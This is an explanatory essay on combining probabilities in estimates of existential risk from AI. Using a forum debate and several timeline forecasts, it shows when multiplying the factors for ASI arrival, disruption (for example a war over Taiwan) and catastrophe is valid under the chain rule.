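# Combining AI timelines with the probability of major disruption: why dependence matters in estimates of existential risk

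## A four-number estimate and the rules for combining probabilities

An estimate of existential risk from AI is a probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Few people can estimate this directly with much confidence, so forecasters usually multiply several probabilities: that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrives by some date; that no war, ban, pandemic or depression disrupts development first; and that the ASI then causes a catastrophe. These events affect one another. A world war, for example, would change the odds of ASI by 2035. Multiplication can still give the right answer, but only if each probability after the first is estimated on the assumption that the earlier events in the list have occurred.

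A short exchange on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, shows how easily people talk past each other on this. Jurkovic (2025), in *Mourning a life without AI*, wrote that it is more likely than not that every human will be dead within 20 years because of advanced AI. One commenter, teradimich, shared the worry but thought that anyone at 50% or more for the near term was overconfident. The probability of extinction, on this view, has to come from a sequence of factors:

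- ASI arrives by 2035 "while maintaining the current trajectory": at most 0.75
- no major disruption to development occurs before 2035: at most 0.8
- the alignment or control problem (roughly, how to make an AI pursue the goals people intend, or at least keep it in check) remains unsolved before 2035: at most 0.9
- unaligned ASI leaves nobody alive: at most 0.9

The product is 0.486. teradimich said they were very uncertain about the values and personally preferred something nearer 0.5 for each, so these are upper bounds rather than best guesses.

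Someone answered, "Probabilities 1 and 2 are correlated, so you can't multiply them." This common objection to such calculations is right under one reading of the 0.75 and wrong under another.

### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

XYZ Homework's *Statistical Inference for Everyone*, adapted from a textbook by Brian Blais, has a weather example that will do for all of them. The chance of rain on Saturday is 0.25. If it rains on Saturday, the chance of rain on Sunday is 0.35; if Saturday is dry, it is 0.15. Those three numbers fix the probability of every kind of weekend:

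| | Rain on Sunday | Dry on Sunday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on Saturday | 0.0875 | 0.1625 | 0.25 |
| Dry on Saturday | 0.1125 | 0.6375 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The totals at the edges are marginal probabilities, which OpenIntro's statistics textbook defines as probabilities based on a single variable without regard to any others. For example, P(rain Sunday) is 0.20, counting both rainy and dry Saturdays. The four inner cells are joint probabilities, the chances that two things both happen. For example, P(rain Saturday and rain Sunday) is 0.0875.

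A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another happens. The formula is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

where the vertical bar means "given" and P(B) must not be zero. Orloff and Bloom, in *Conditional Probability, Independence and Bayes' Theorem*, describe it as a matter of restricting attention: throw away every case in which B fails, and see what proportion of the remaining cases have A. For rain on Sunday given rain on Saturday that is 0.0875 / 0.25, which returns the 0.35 of the original description.

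Two events are independent if learning that one happened leaves the probability of the other where it was, so that P(A | B) = P(A). In that case, and only in that case, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). The weekend fails this test, since rain on Saturday lifts the chance of rain on Sunday from 0.20 to 0.35. The reply on LessWrong used the word "correlated", which for events comes to the same thing: the University of Hong Kong's *Correlation* treats "uncorrelated" and "independent" as synonyms. There is a number for it, too. *Dependence of events revisited* gives a coefficient of dependence for two events,

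D = (P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)) / √(P(A)P(B)(1 − P(A))(1 − P(B))),

and it equals the ordinary correlation coefficient between two variables that take the value 1 when their event happens and 0 when it does not. For the rainy weekend D is about 0.22. If D is zero the events are independent, and if it is anything else they are not.

Multiplying the two marginals gives 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, but the true chance of a wholly wet weekend is 0.0875, which is 75% higher. The Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes a pediatrician who made the same mistake, squaring the probability of one crib death, 1 in 8,500, to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths in the Clark family. But crib deaths tend to run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or a shared environment, so a second death is more likely after a first than the multiplication assumes.

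What the reply left out is that a correct multiplication exists for dependent events as well. Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), and the same step repeated gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The University of Washington's *Independence + Chain Rule* (2026), a set of lecture slides, gives the rule for any number of steps as "multiply the probability of each step, conditioning on all previous steps". The rule does not require the steps to be independent. In the weekend example, the chance that both days are wet is 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875, as in the table. The steps can also be taken in any order. Starting with Sunday, one multiplies 0.20 by 0.4375, the chance that Saturday was wet given a wet Sunday, and again gets 0.0875.

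The words "all previous steps" matter when there are more than two events. Suppose someone rolls a red die and a blue die, and consider three events: the red die shows 3, the blue die shows 5, and the sum is 7. In this example, from University of Washington slides, any two of the events are independent, but all three can't happen together because 3 and 5 add up to 8. Multiplying the three individual probabilities gives 1/216, but the correct answer is zero. So checking the first two factors of a four-factor estimate for independence, or even every pair, is not enough to justify multiplying their individual probabilities.

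The last rule needed is the law of total probability, which recovers a marginal from its conditional parts:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

This is where the 0.20 for Sunday came from: 0.35 × 0.25 after a wet Saturday, plus 0.15 × 0.75 after a dry one.

### What the 0.75 could mean

The reply therefore states its rule too broadly. Multiplying correctly conditioned probabilities always gives the joint probability, however strongly the events depend on one another, whereas multiplying the marginal probabilities of dependent events generally does not. Whether 0.75 × 0.8 is a mistake depends on whether the 0.75 is a marginal or a conditional probability.

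Suppose 0.75 is P(ASI | no disruption), the probability of ASI by 2035 given that no major disruption occurs. Multiplying it by P(no disruption), which is 0.8, gives 0.6, a valid joint probability that ASI arrives by 2035 and no major disruption occurs. The two events are dependent, but the 0.75 already incorporates that dependence, so the objection fails.

The wording favors this interpretation, since "while maintaining the current trajectory" reads like a condition. In a follow-up comment, teradimich also said that many forecasters seem to have in mind a trajectory that wars, sanctions or restrictions on research could break, though surveys of forecasters may or may not support this. Leaving a condition partly unstated is also normal. In the shorthand Orloff and Bloom use for probability trees, the label at the end of a branch names only the latest event but stands for that event together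 with everything before it on the path, and the number on the branch is conditional on those earlier events. A list of factors in a forum comment is a tree of this kind with only one path drawn.

Suppose instead that 0.75 is a marginal probability: the probability of ASI by 2035 with everything taken into account, including wars and bans. Then the objection holds, because a forecaster who arrived at 0.75 this way has already lowered the number for possible disruptions, and multiplying by 0.8 lowers it again. The correct joint probability is P(no disruption) × P(ASI | no disruption), and the second factor must be above 0.75 if disruption makes ASI less likely. For example, if ASI still arrives by 2035 in a quarter of the disrupted futures, P(ASI | no disruption) must be 0.875 for the marginal to equal 0.75. The joint probability is then 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7 instead of 0.6.

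The product is also valid, by the chain rule, if 0.75 is still a marginal probability and 0.8 is the probability of no disruption given that ASI arrives by 2035. This reading matches the order of the list. But nothing in the phrase "no major disruption to development before 2035" suggests that condition, and it seems unlikely that anyone meant it.

### ASI that arrives despite a disruption

So the multiplication is probably sound, but it doesn't give the risk of extinction from ASI. The 0.6 covers only futures with no major disruption on the way, and a disruption large enough to change the course of AI development might not stop it. A depression, for example, might cut investment for three years and delay ASI until 2034.

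The law of total probability supplies the missing piece, at the price of one more number: P(ASI by 2035 | disruption). Take 0.25, purely for illustration. Then

P(ASI) = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65.

If the last two factors stay at 0.9 each, the final figure is 0.65 × 0.81, or about 0.53.

A forecaster has to estimate the probability of ASI given a disruption separately, and teradimich gave no estimate. Subtracting 0.75 from 1 gives 0.25, but that is the probability that ASI fails to arrive given no disruption, which concerns a different set of futures. In the University of Washington slides, substituting one of these probabilities for the other is marked as an error.

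With the other numbers fixed, the total passes 50% once P(ASI | disruption) exceeds about 0.09, which is a low threshold. Someone who thinks that even one disrupted future in ten still produces ASI by 2035 gets a total above 50%.

| Meaning of the 0.75 | Futures included | Probability of ASI by 2035 in those futures | Times 0.9 × 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given no disruption | Undisrupted only | 0.60 | 0.486 |
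| Given no disruption | All, with 0.25 for ASI after a disruption | 0.65 | 0.527 |
| Overall probability | All | 0.75 | 0.608 |

The last row omits the 0.8. If the 0.75 already accounts for disruption and the aim is to estimate the total risk from ASI, the 0.8 is not needed.

The argument was about whether the risk is above or below 50%, and the same four numbers can give either answer depending on what they mean. This kind of ambiguity doesn't always change the answer. In the comments on *Mourning a life without AI*, Jurkovic gave about 85% for ASI within our lifetimes and about two thirds for "doom", without specifying whether the two thirds assumes that ASI arrives. If it does, the joint probability is about 57%; if it is an overall figure, the probability of doom is about 67%. Both are above 50%. Another participant gave a 1% probability of superintelligence within 20 years and a 5% probability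 of its killing everyone within 100 years of its creation. The 5% explicitly assumes that superintelligence exists, so multiplying the two gives the joint probability, 0.05%.

### Multiplying upper limits

teradimich wrote "at most" before every number, which might seem to make the estimate safe: if each factor is no higher than its limit, surely the product is no higher than the product of the limits. That is true of the factors in the chain rule. It is not true of marginals. "The chance of rain on Saturday is at most 0.25" and "the chance of rain on Sunday is at most 0.20" are both correct statements about the weekend above, and yet the chance of rain on both days is 0.0875, well over their product of 0.05.

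For 0.486 to be an upper limit, the first 0.9 must be an upper limit on the probability that alignment remains unsolved *given* that ASI has arrived by 2035 without a disruption, and the last 0.9 must be an upper limit given all of that and unsolved alignment. This is more demanding than it looks, because someone might accept "at most 0.9" for alignment remaining unsolved in general but be less comfortable with it after picturing only the futures in which ASI came quickly and nothing slowed it down.

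Even with every factor properly conditioned, 0.486 is an upper limit only for the path without a disruption. If the probability of ASI after a disruption is at most 0.25, and the two 0.9s also hold there, the limit on the total risk is 0.53. The estimate therefore doesn't prove that the risk is below 50%. It doesn't show that the risk is above 50% either, since a ceiling of 0.53 is compatible with a risk of 5%. With 0.5 for each of the four factors, which is closer to teradimich's own inclination, the product is about 0.06, or 0.09 after adding the disrupted futures with a 0.25 probability of ASI.

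The person who objected to the multiplication then offered a better argument for much the same conclusion. On Manifold, a prediction market site where the price of a question serves as a probability, a market with 34 traders put ASI by 2035 at about 40%. Extinction caused by ASI that arrives by 2035 cannot be more probable than the arrival itself, so if the market is right, the risk from that source is at most 0.4, with no multiplication needed. If the question covers ASI whether or not a disruption comes first, the market's 40% should be compared with the overall 0.65, not with the 0.6 that the objector used. The objector also noticed that the two sides had been using different dates. Jurkovic's 20 years run to 2045, but teradimich's four factors stop at 2035, so their product leaves out ASI that arrives in 2040, which the disputed claim includes.

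## Finding out what a timeline forecast assumes

Whether teradimich's estimate should include the 0.8 for "no disruption" depends on where the 0.75 came from. If the 0.75 already accounts for disruption, multiplying by 0.8 counts disruption twice and makes the total risk a fifth too low. If the 0.75 is conditional on no disruption, leaving out the 0.8 makes the total about 15% too high, on the numbers used so far.

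Forecasters often leave it unclear whether their probabilities account for possible disruption or assume there won't be any. As a rule of thumb, if a survey asks when something will happen without attaching conditions, the answers are overall probabilities, because a war that delayed or prevented it would make the right answer "later" or "never". But if modelers leave wars out of a model, its output assumes there won't be any.

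### Expert surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much-quoted forecast that is explicitly conditional. The survey, conducted in the fall of 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some questions asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060.

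So anyone who uses the 2047 figure still has to allow for disruption. But the survey's condition doesn't quite match teradimich's. A ban on training large AI models would be a major disruption to AI development but would leave most of science unaffected, so respondents who expected a ban may or may not have ignored it in their forecasts. Respondents were also told to consider feasibility, not adoption, so a machine that companies could build but a government forbids might still count.

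The same survey had a second set of questions, on the "full automation of labor", without the assumption about disruption. The combined forecast for these was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. The two milestones sound nearly identical (one is about all tasks, the other about all occupations), but their 50% dates are about 70 years apart. One possible explanation that Grace and colleagues mention is that respondents allowed for the possibility of disruption when answering the second set.

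Disruption probably isn't the main reason for the gap. Suppose that the two milestones are the same event and that disruption explains the whole gap. The forecast conditional on no disruption rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so it should be somewhere near 30% in 2037, when the forecast for full automation is only 10%. By the law of total probability, that 10% can't be lower than 0.3 × P(no disruption by 2037), so the chance of no disruption would be a third at most. These researchers would then have put the chance of a major disruption to science within 14 years at two-thirds or more, which is hard to believe. Wording alone can also move the answers a long way. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away, although both groups were given the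 same assumption about disruption.

The framing effects are so large that the exact dates don't deserve much weight. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, casts doubt on the specific numbers, partly because forecasting AI takes different skills from researching it. The survey is also three years old.

A more recent panel left out the assumption about disruption but introduced a different condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the eighth wave of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute's definition of AGI is a commercially available system that

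- outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert said 80%. The question as the institute describes it includes no instruction to set wars or bans aside, and another question in the same wave was about what might enable or block AGI by 2040. So the 80% is an overall probability, and multiplying it by a further chance of "no disruption" would count the risk of disruption twice.

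The dates need more care. Experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, but all of these assume that the panel does come to agree before 2100. It is easy to lose this condition, and the heading above the result reads as though 2050 were the plain median. To get overall probabilities, one has to multiply by 0.8:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40
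- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60

The overall probability reaches 50% at around 2057, seven years later than the published median. This is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Multiplying by 0.8 is correct here. This 0.8 is unrelated to teradimich's and accounts for every reason AGI might not appear this century, including the possibility that it is too hard.

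The 2026 panel gives a later date than the 2023 survey, even though its milestone looks easier, with no physical tasks and a looser limit on cost. The assumption about disruption may explain some of the difference, but the panel also consists of different people, and they have to agree that AGI exists, which could take time.

### Models

Most models of AI progress take the growth of computing power and staff as given, so the place to look for a hidden assumption is in those inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, has a model small enough to inspect. Its central equation is

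S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it grows. L is human labor, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of AI research and development that AI can do. As f rises, human researchers concentrate on the fewer tasks that remain, which speeds up progress. The exponents set the returns to labor and computing power, and how quickly improvements get harder to find.

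Kwa fixes the paths of computing power (C) and the number of researchers (L) in advance. C grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029 and more slowly after that, while L doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Only the other quantities vary between simulations, so the spread in the results reflects uncertainty about the technology. Every simulation has the same uninterrupted supply of chips. A war or a funding crash would appear as a drop in C or L, and no simulation includes one.

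The median result is that AI can do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. Kwa also thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers by the end of 2035, unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it. Kwa states these exceptions clearly, but they cover more than disruption. The "wall" includes a slowdown in computing power and staff around 2030 combined with a failure to find new ways of improving the models, which could happen in a peaceful world. Anyone who wants an overall probability from this forecast has to allow for that too.

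The more elaborate AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model includes trends for computing power and labor, but it doesn't treat data as a separate bottleneck. It also leaves out the automation of hardware research and the possibility of wars or bans.

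The group's forecasters then use their judgment to adjust the model's output. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Eli Lifland lengthened the model's timelines to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. Daniel Kokotajlo mostly accepted the output and moved the date one month earlier.

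Adjustments like these don't necessarily account for war or regulation. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a LessWrong post written after the group released its model in December 2025, complained that forecasters don't make clear whether their forecasts do. At the time, traders on Manifold put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at around 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, perhaps without counting blockades. According to the post, forecasts that consider such a war at all tend to treat it as a fight over AI, though China might well invade for unrelated reasons. The post accepts that a model can reasonably leave out shocks from outside, but argues that forecasters should flag the omission and ideally estimate how likely the shocks are.

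Kokotajlo replied in the comments on a different point. The post had described the group as expecting AI to take off in the 2030s, which Kokotajlo thought was misleading. The author corrected the text and agreed that the argument matters less to someone confident of ASI before 2030. That seems right, since a shorter wait leaves less time for an unrelated war to break out.

The complaint was justified. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, gave median dates for the Automated Coder of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) but did not mention disruption. In August the group admitted that it had not been clear. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice the forecasters "hadn't thought much about this", and some had explicitly excluded such slowdowns. So readers cannot tell from the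 April medians whether a further discount for disruption is due.

From August on, the forecasts are conditional on things going "as fast as is technically feasible". The group considers this more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. Knowing the condition also makes it easier to apply the chain rule. But this only partly answers the complaint, because readers still have to estimate the chance of a slowdown.

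The new condition is also stricter than "no major disruption". It excludes a modest safety law that delays each new model by six months, and it excludes companies that choose to hold back. Multiplying by the probability of no major disruption would therefore miss the milder slowdowns, while multiplying by the probability of full speed would treat every slowed future as one in which the milestone never comes. Halstead's 80% by January 2035 can serve as an example. The other numbers here are invented:

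| Future | Probability | Automated Coder by January 2035 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Mild slowdown | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Major disruption | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| All futures | 1.0 | | 0.66 |

The overall probability is 0.66. The first row alone would give 0.40, which is much too low unless slowdowns almost always stop progress.

### Markets and forecasting sites

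About 1,900 people have made predictions on *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. In early December 2026 the estimate was April 15, 2030. The question's full title requires that someone devise, test and publicly announce the system. According to Manifold's copy of the question, which has the same name, the same criteria apply to both. They require a single unified software system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio.

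A forecaster answering this question has to account for disruptions, because a war that delays the system also delays the date on which the question resolves. Metaculus lists a war over Taiwan, strong US regulation and a loss of funding for AI companies among the factors affecting the forecast. The forecast therefore needs no further discount for disruption. The list also includes an AI Futures Project update of November 10, 2026, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Judging by that title, the group's forecasts have moved earlier since August.

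The copy on Manifold showed an expected date of 2036 in April 2026. This is an average over dates as late as 2100, so a modest chance of very late arrival makes it much later than the median. The six-year difference from Metaculus therefore does not show that the two forecasts make different assumptions about war.

Catastrophe can also prevent such questions from resolving. If an AI kills everyone before anybody has tested and announced it, no "general AI system" has arrived by the question's definition. On a prediction market, winnings are worthless to traders if they are dead, and perhaps worth little to them if AI has made everyone very rich. A trader who cares only about winnings should therefore ignore the futures in which the payout is worthless.

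Suppose this trader thinks that AI will reach the milestone by some date with probability p, and that in a fraction c of those futures the payout is worthless. A bet on "yes" is then worth something with probability p(1 − c), a bet on "no" with probability 1 − p, and the fair price of "yes" is

q = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the price is 0.44 instead of 0.5. Solving for p gives the belief behind a given price:

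p = q / (1 − c + qc).

This affects how to read the Manifold market that put ASI by 2035 at about 40%, a figure one of the LessWrong commenters used as a ceiling on the risk. If c, the share of ASI futures in which people die before the market pays out, is 0.2, a price of 0.40 implies that traders put the probability of ASI by 2035 at 0.45. If the traders were as pessimistic as teradimich's upper limits, c would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the same price would imply a probability of 0.78.

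That isn't a good reason to believe 0.78. Most traders are surely less pessimistic, the market might pay out well before any catastrophe, and Manifold runs on play money, so many people may enter what they think. But the 40% is a weaker argument against someone who expects ASI to kill everyone than against someone who doesn't. A market on human extinction is the extreme case, because c is 1 and the fair price is therefore zero whatever the traders believe.

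### Which forecasts need a further discount

None of these forecasts is about ASI, so none can replace the 0.75 directly, but each can serve as a rough upper limit if ASI comes no earlier than the milestone it covers. For example, the expert panel's overall figure of 0.20 for AGI by 2039 suggests at most 0.20 for ASI by 2035. The four-number estimate then becomes 0.20 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.16 without the factor for disruption, or 0.13 if that factor is included by mistake. The mistake is worth avoiding, but it changes the estimate far less than using the panel's figure instead of teradimich's 0.75 does.

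| Forecast | Latest figure | Assumption about disruption | Further discount for disruption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, high-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 (2023 survey) | No major disruption to science | Yes |
| Grace and colleagues, full automation of labor | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 (2023 survey) | None stated | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 80% before 2100, about 40% by 2050 (spring 2026) | None stated | No, but multiply the published date percentages by 0.8 |
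| METR, over 99% automation of AI research | Median late 2032 (February 2026) | Steady growth in computing power and staff | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (Halstead, August 2026) | As fast as technically feasible | Yes, including for mild slowdowns |
| Metaculus, general AI system | April 2030 (December 2026) | None stated | No |
| Manifold, same question | Expected date 2036 (April 2026) | None stated | No |

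## Tracing how AI progress and disruption affect each other

A forecaster who finds that a timeline forecast leaves out disruption still has to estimate how a disruption would change the date. The calculation so far has assumed that disruption delays AI, with a 0.25 probability of ASI by 2035 after a disruption and 0.75 without one. This is probably right for a war over Taiwan. But wars can also speed up research, and fast AI progress can provoke an attack or a ban, so it helps to work out the direction of each effect before estimating its size.

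### How a war over Taiwan would delay AI

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, produces more than 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). The Deep Dive's *Taiwan Chips In Limbo* describes it as the only maker of Nvidia's advanced AI processors. The industry has little slack to absorb a loss of TSMC's output. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* recounts that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has acknowledged that AI data centers were short of chips, not electricity.

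Even a distant war can disrupt chip supply. The war in the Middle East threatened to slowly raise Taiwanese chipmakers' costs for gas, helium, freight and power, which The Deep Dive considered a more immediate danger than a sudden shutdown. An invasion of Taiwan would be far worse, since one side or the other would probably destroy many of the factories.

Estimates of how long the damage would last vary widely. The LessWrong post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". These estimates measure different things, since the first is about matching one company's technology and the second is about world output.

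Suppose a war breaks out in 2029 and delays every later AI milestone by the full estimated time. With a 20-month delay, ASI still arrives before 2035 in any future where it would have arrived before May 2033 without the war, so the war lowers the probability only modestly. A 15-year delay makes P(ASI by 2035 | war) zero.

A delay in chip production wouldn't necessarily delay AI by the same amount, though, because companies would keep the chips they already had, the US would have TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could make, and researchers could go on improving algorithms. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* adjusts the dates of the AI 2027 scenario to account for an invasion, and quotes that scenario's estimate that about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving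 at the old rate, progress would run at about half speed. It would probably be slower than that, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

Other effects of a war would add to the delay. Vision of Humanity, a website about peace and conflict, estimates that a blockade of Taiwan would cut world output by 2.8% in the first year, China's by about 7% and Taiwan's by nearly 40%. Investors might well stop paying for data centers in such a slump. One commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a LessWrong post about a possible world war, pointed out that the US and China might destroy each other's power grids.

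So the dependence is negative, meaning a Taiwan war makes ASI by 2035 less likely. How much less is very uncertain, and the 0.25 could easily be 0.1 or 0.5.

### Current odds of an invasion

The Manifold odds in the LessWrong post are now about a year old. They put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. By late July 2026, Polymarket traders, who bet real money, put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at 13%, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*

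Most of that drop can be explained without assuming that anyone became less worried. The older figure covered about two years and the newer one about 17 months, and a 22% risk spread evenly over two years comes to about 16% over 17 months. The two sites also have different users. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters already gave a 12% chance of an invasion by 2028 in response to *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022).

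News since July suggests the near-term risk has fallen further. US officials see an invasion before 2028 as increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters story from October. One reason is an anti-corruption purge that has left only two active members, including Xi Jinping, on the seven-seat commission that runs China's military. Another is that Beijing wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government.

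That second reason only postpones the danger. The officials thought China might turn more to force from 2028 on if Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins again. Ha (2026) reports in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* that the party made large gains in recent local elections but failed to unseat opposition incumbents in key cities. These results are weak evidence about a presidential race more than a year away. Hobepappel (2026), in *Taiwan Strait Threat Assessment*, was less worried and doubted that China would attack in 2028 or perhaps even in 2029.

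The chain rule gives a rough update of the 37%. The old odds imply a 19% chance of invasion in 2028 or 2029 if none happens earlier (0.15 / 0.78). Keeping that 19% and replacing the 22% with 13% gives

0.13 + 0.87 × 0.19 = 0.30,

or about 30% before 2030. This mixes two markets and takes no account of the autumn's news, so it could be off by several points.

The definition of a disruption matters more than any of these updates. In October 2025, 88 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a full-scale Chinese blockade of Taiwan at 40% before 2030 and 70% before 2035. If every such blockade counts as a major disruption, the probability of no disruption before 2035 is at most 0.3, far below teradimich's ceiling of 0.8. But counting every blockade also makes the average disruption milder, so the probability of ASI despite a disruption should go up. Klingler-Vidra argues in *How Taiwan came to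 dominate the global chip industry* that even days or weeks without Taiwan's advanced chips would affect supplies and prices around the world, but a blockade that short would hardly change the year ASI arrives.

### Rapid AI progress can provoke a disruption

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI has a reason to strike first. Stratechery applies this to Taiwan, arguing that if only the US had AI powerful enough to decide a war, China's best move would be to take out TSMC. In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan because the US has more computing power. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* mentions another scenario, in which China blockades the island as late as 2034 in response to US cyberattacks on Chinese AI development.

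These are guesses about how leaders would behave once they saw AI as decisive, and there is little sign that AI determines China's timing now. The officials who spoke to Reuters talked about purges, military readiness and elections, and none of the reasons they gave for China's timing concerned AI. The effect is probably weak today and would grow as AI becomes more capable, so using the same probability of war for every future would leave it out.

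Regulation is a less violent response to the same progress. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called the least bad plan it knew of, and in August it published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for domestic regulation. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. So some of the people who expect powerful AI soonest are also trying to get governments to control its pace. Their proposals may never become law, but each striking new capability probably makes it easier to argue for a slowdown, and unrest over lost jobs could add to the pressure for one.

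This has an awkward consequence for the first factor in the four-number estimate. If fast progress provokes disruption, the absence of disruption is evidence that progress was slow. Suppose that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ASI by 2035 if nothing disrupts it | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Chance of a disruption | 0.3 | 0.1 |

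A model that leaves out wars and bans would give 0.75 for ASI by 2035, the average of 0.95 and 0.55. The overall chance of no disruption is 0.8, so both numbers match teradimich's. But the futures with no disruption include more slow ones (0.45) than fast ones (0.35), and the joint probability of ASI and no disruption is

0.35 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.58,

not 0.60. Dividing by 0.8 gives P(ASI | no disruption) = 0.725.

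So even a forecast that clearly assumes no disruption may not be the conditional probability used in the chain rule. Removing war from a model leaves the probability of fast progress unchanged, whereas conditioning on no war gives less weight to the fast futures in which war would have been likely. Here the correction is only two and a half percentage points, but it would be larger if disruption depended more strongly on the speed of progress.

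### A disruption can speed AI up

Wars also lead governments to spend heavily on military research. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that leaders might realize how important AI is in the middle of a conflict and start secret crash programs like the Manhattan Project. The post also says the two countries might instead sabotage each other so thoroughly that they delay AGI by a long time.

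China might also capture the factories intact. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, argue that control of TSMC could end Chinese developers' shortage of computing power and let them advance quickly, perhaps past the US. Running the factories would require TSMC's engineers to cooperate and foreign suppliers to keep sending materials. According to the LessWrong post, China is unlikely to secure that cooperation, and the main effect would probably be that everyone loses access to Taiwanese production.

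Another part of Yadav and Reason's report gives a better argument for the speed-up. They estimate, using figures from around 2023, that training a leading model on older chips would raise the total cost by a factor of less than 10 to 20. That would put off most companies, but a government at war might pay it.

A war over Taiwan could slow AI progress by disrupting the supply of chips, or speed it up by boosting military research. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a Manifold question with about 15 traders that pays out only if a war happens, stood at 18%. One participant argued that such a war would probably be too short for military research to outweigh the disruption to chips. A US official who spoke to Reuters also thought that China had learned from the wars in Iran and Ukraine to move quickly, though a war planned to be short can still last longer. A play-money market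 this small is weak evidence, but its forecast that a war probably wouldn't shorten timelines seems right, because the loss of any destroyed chip factories would outlast the fighting.

An unlikely speed-up can still matter. Suppose that ASI by 2035 has a probability of 0.85 after a war that speeds AI up and 0.20 after a war that slows it down. These two numbers are invented. With the market's 18%,

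P(ASI by 2035 | war) = 0.18 × 0.85 + 0.82 × 0.20 = 0.32.

Nearly half of the 0.32 comes from the unlikely case, so someone who pictures only the typical war will put the number too low.

A war could also make ASI more dangerous once it arrives. Yadav and Reason expect that if China captured TSMC, Western developers might cut corners to stay ahead, and Chinese regulators might fail to keep up with their own industry. Another commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* worried about a war that left the US and China with roughly equal computing power. Neither side would then have a lead it could safely give up if its AI turned out to be misaligned. These effects would raise the last two factors of the estimate, the two 0.9s, even if the war delayed ASI.

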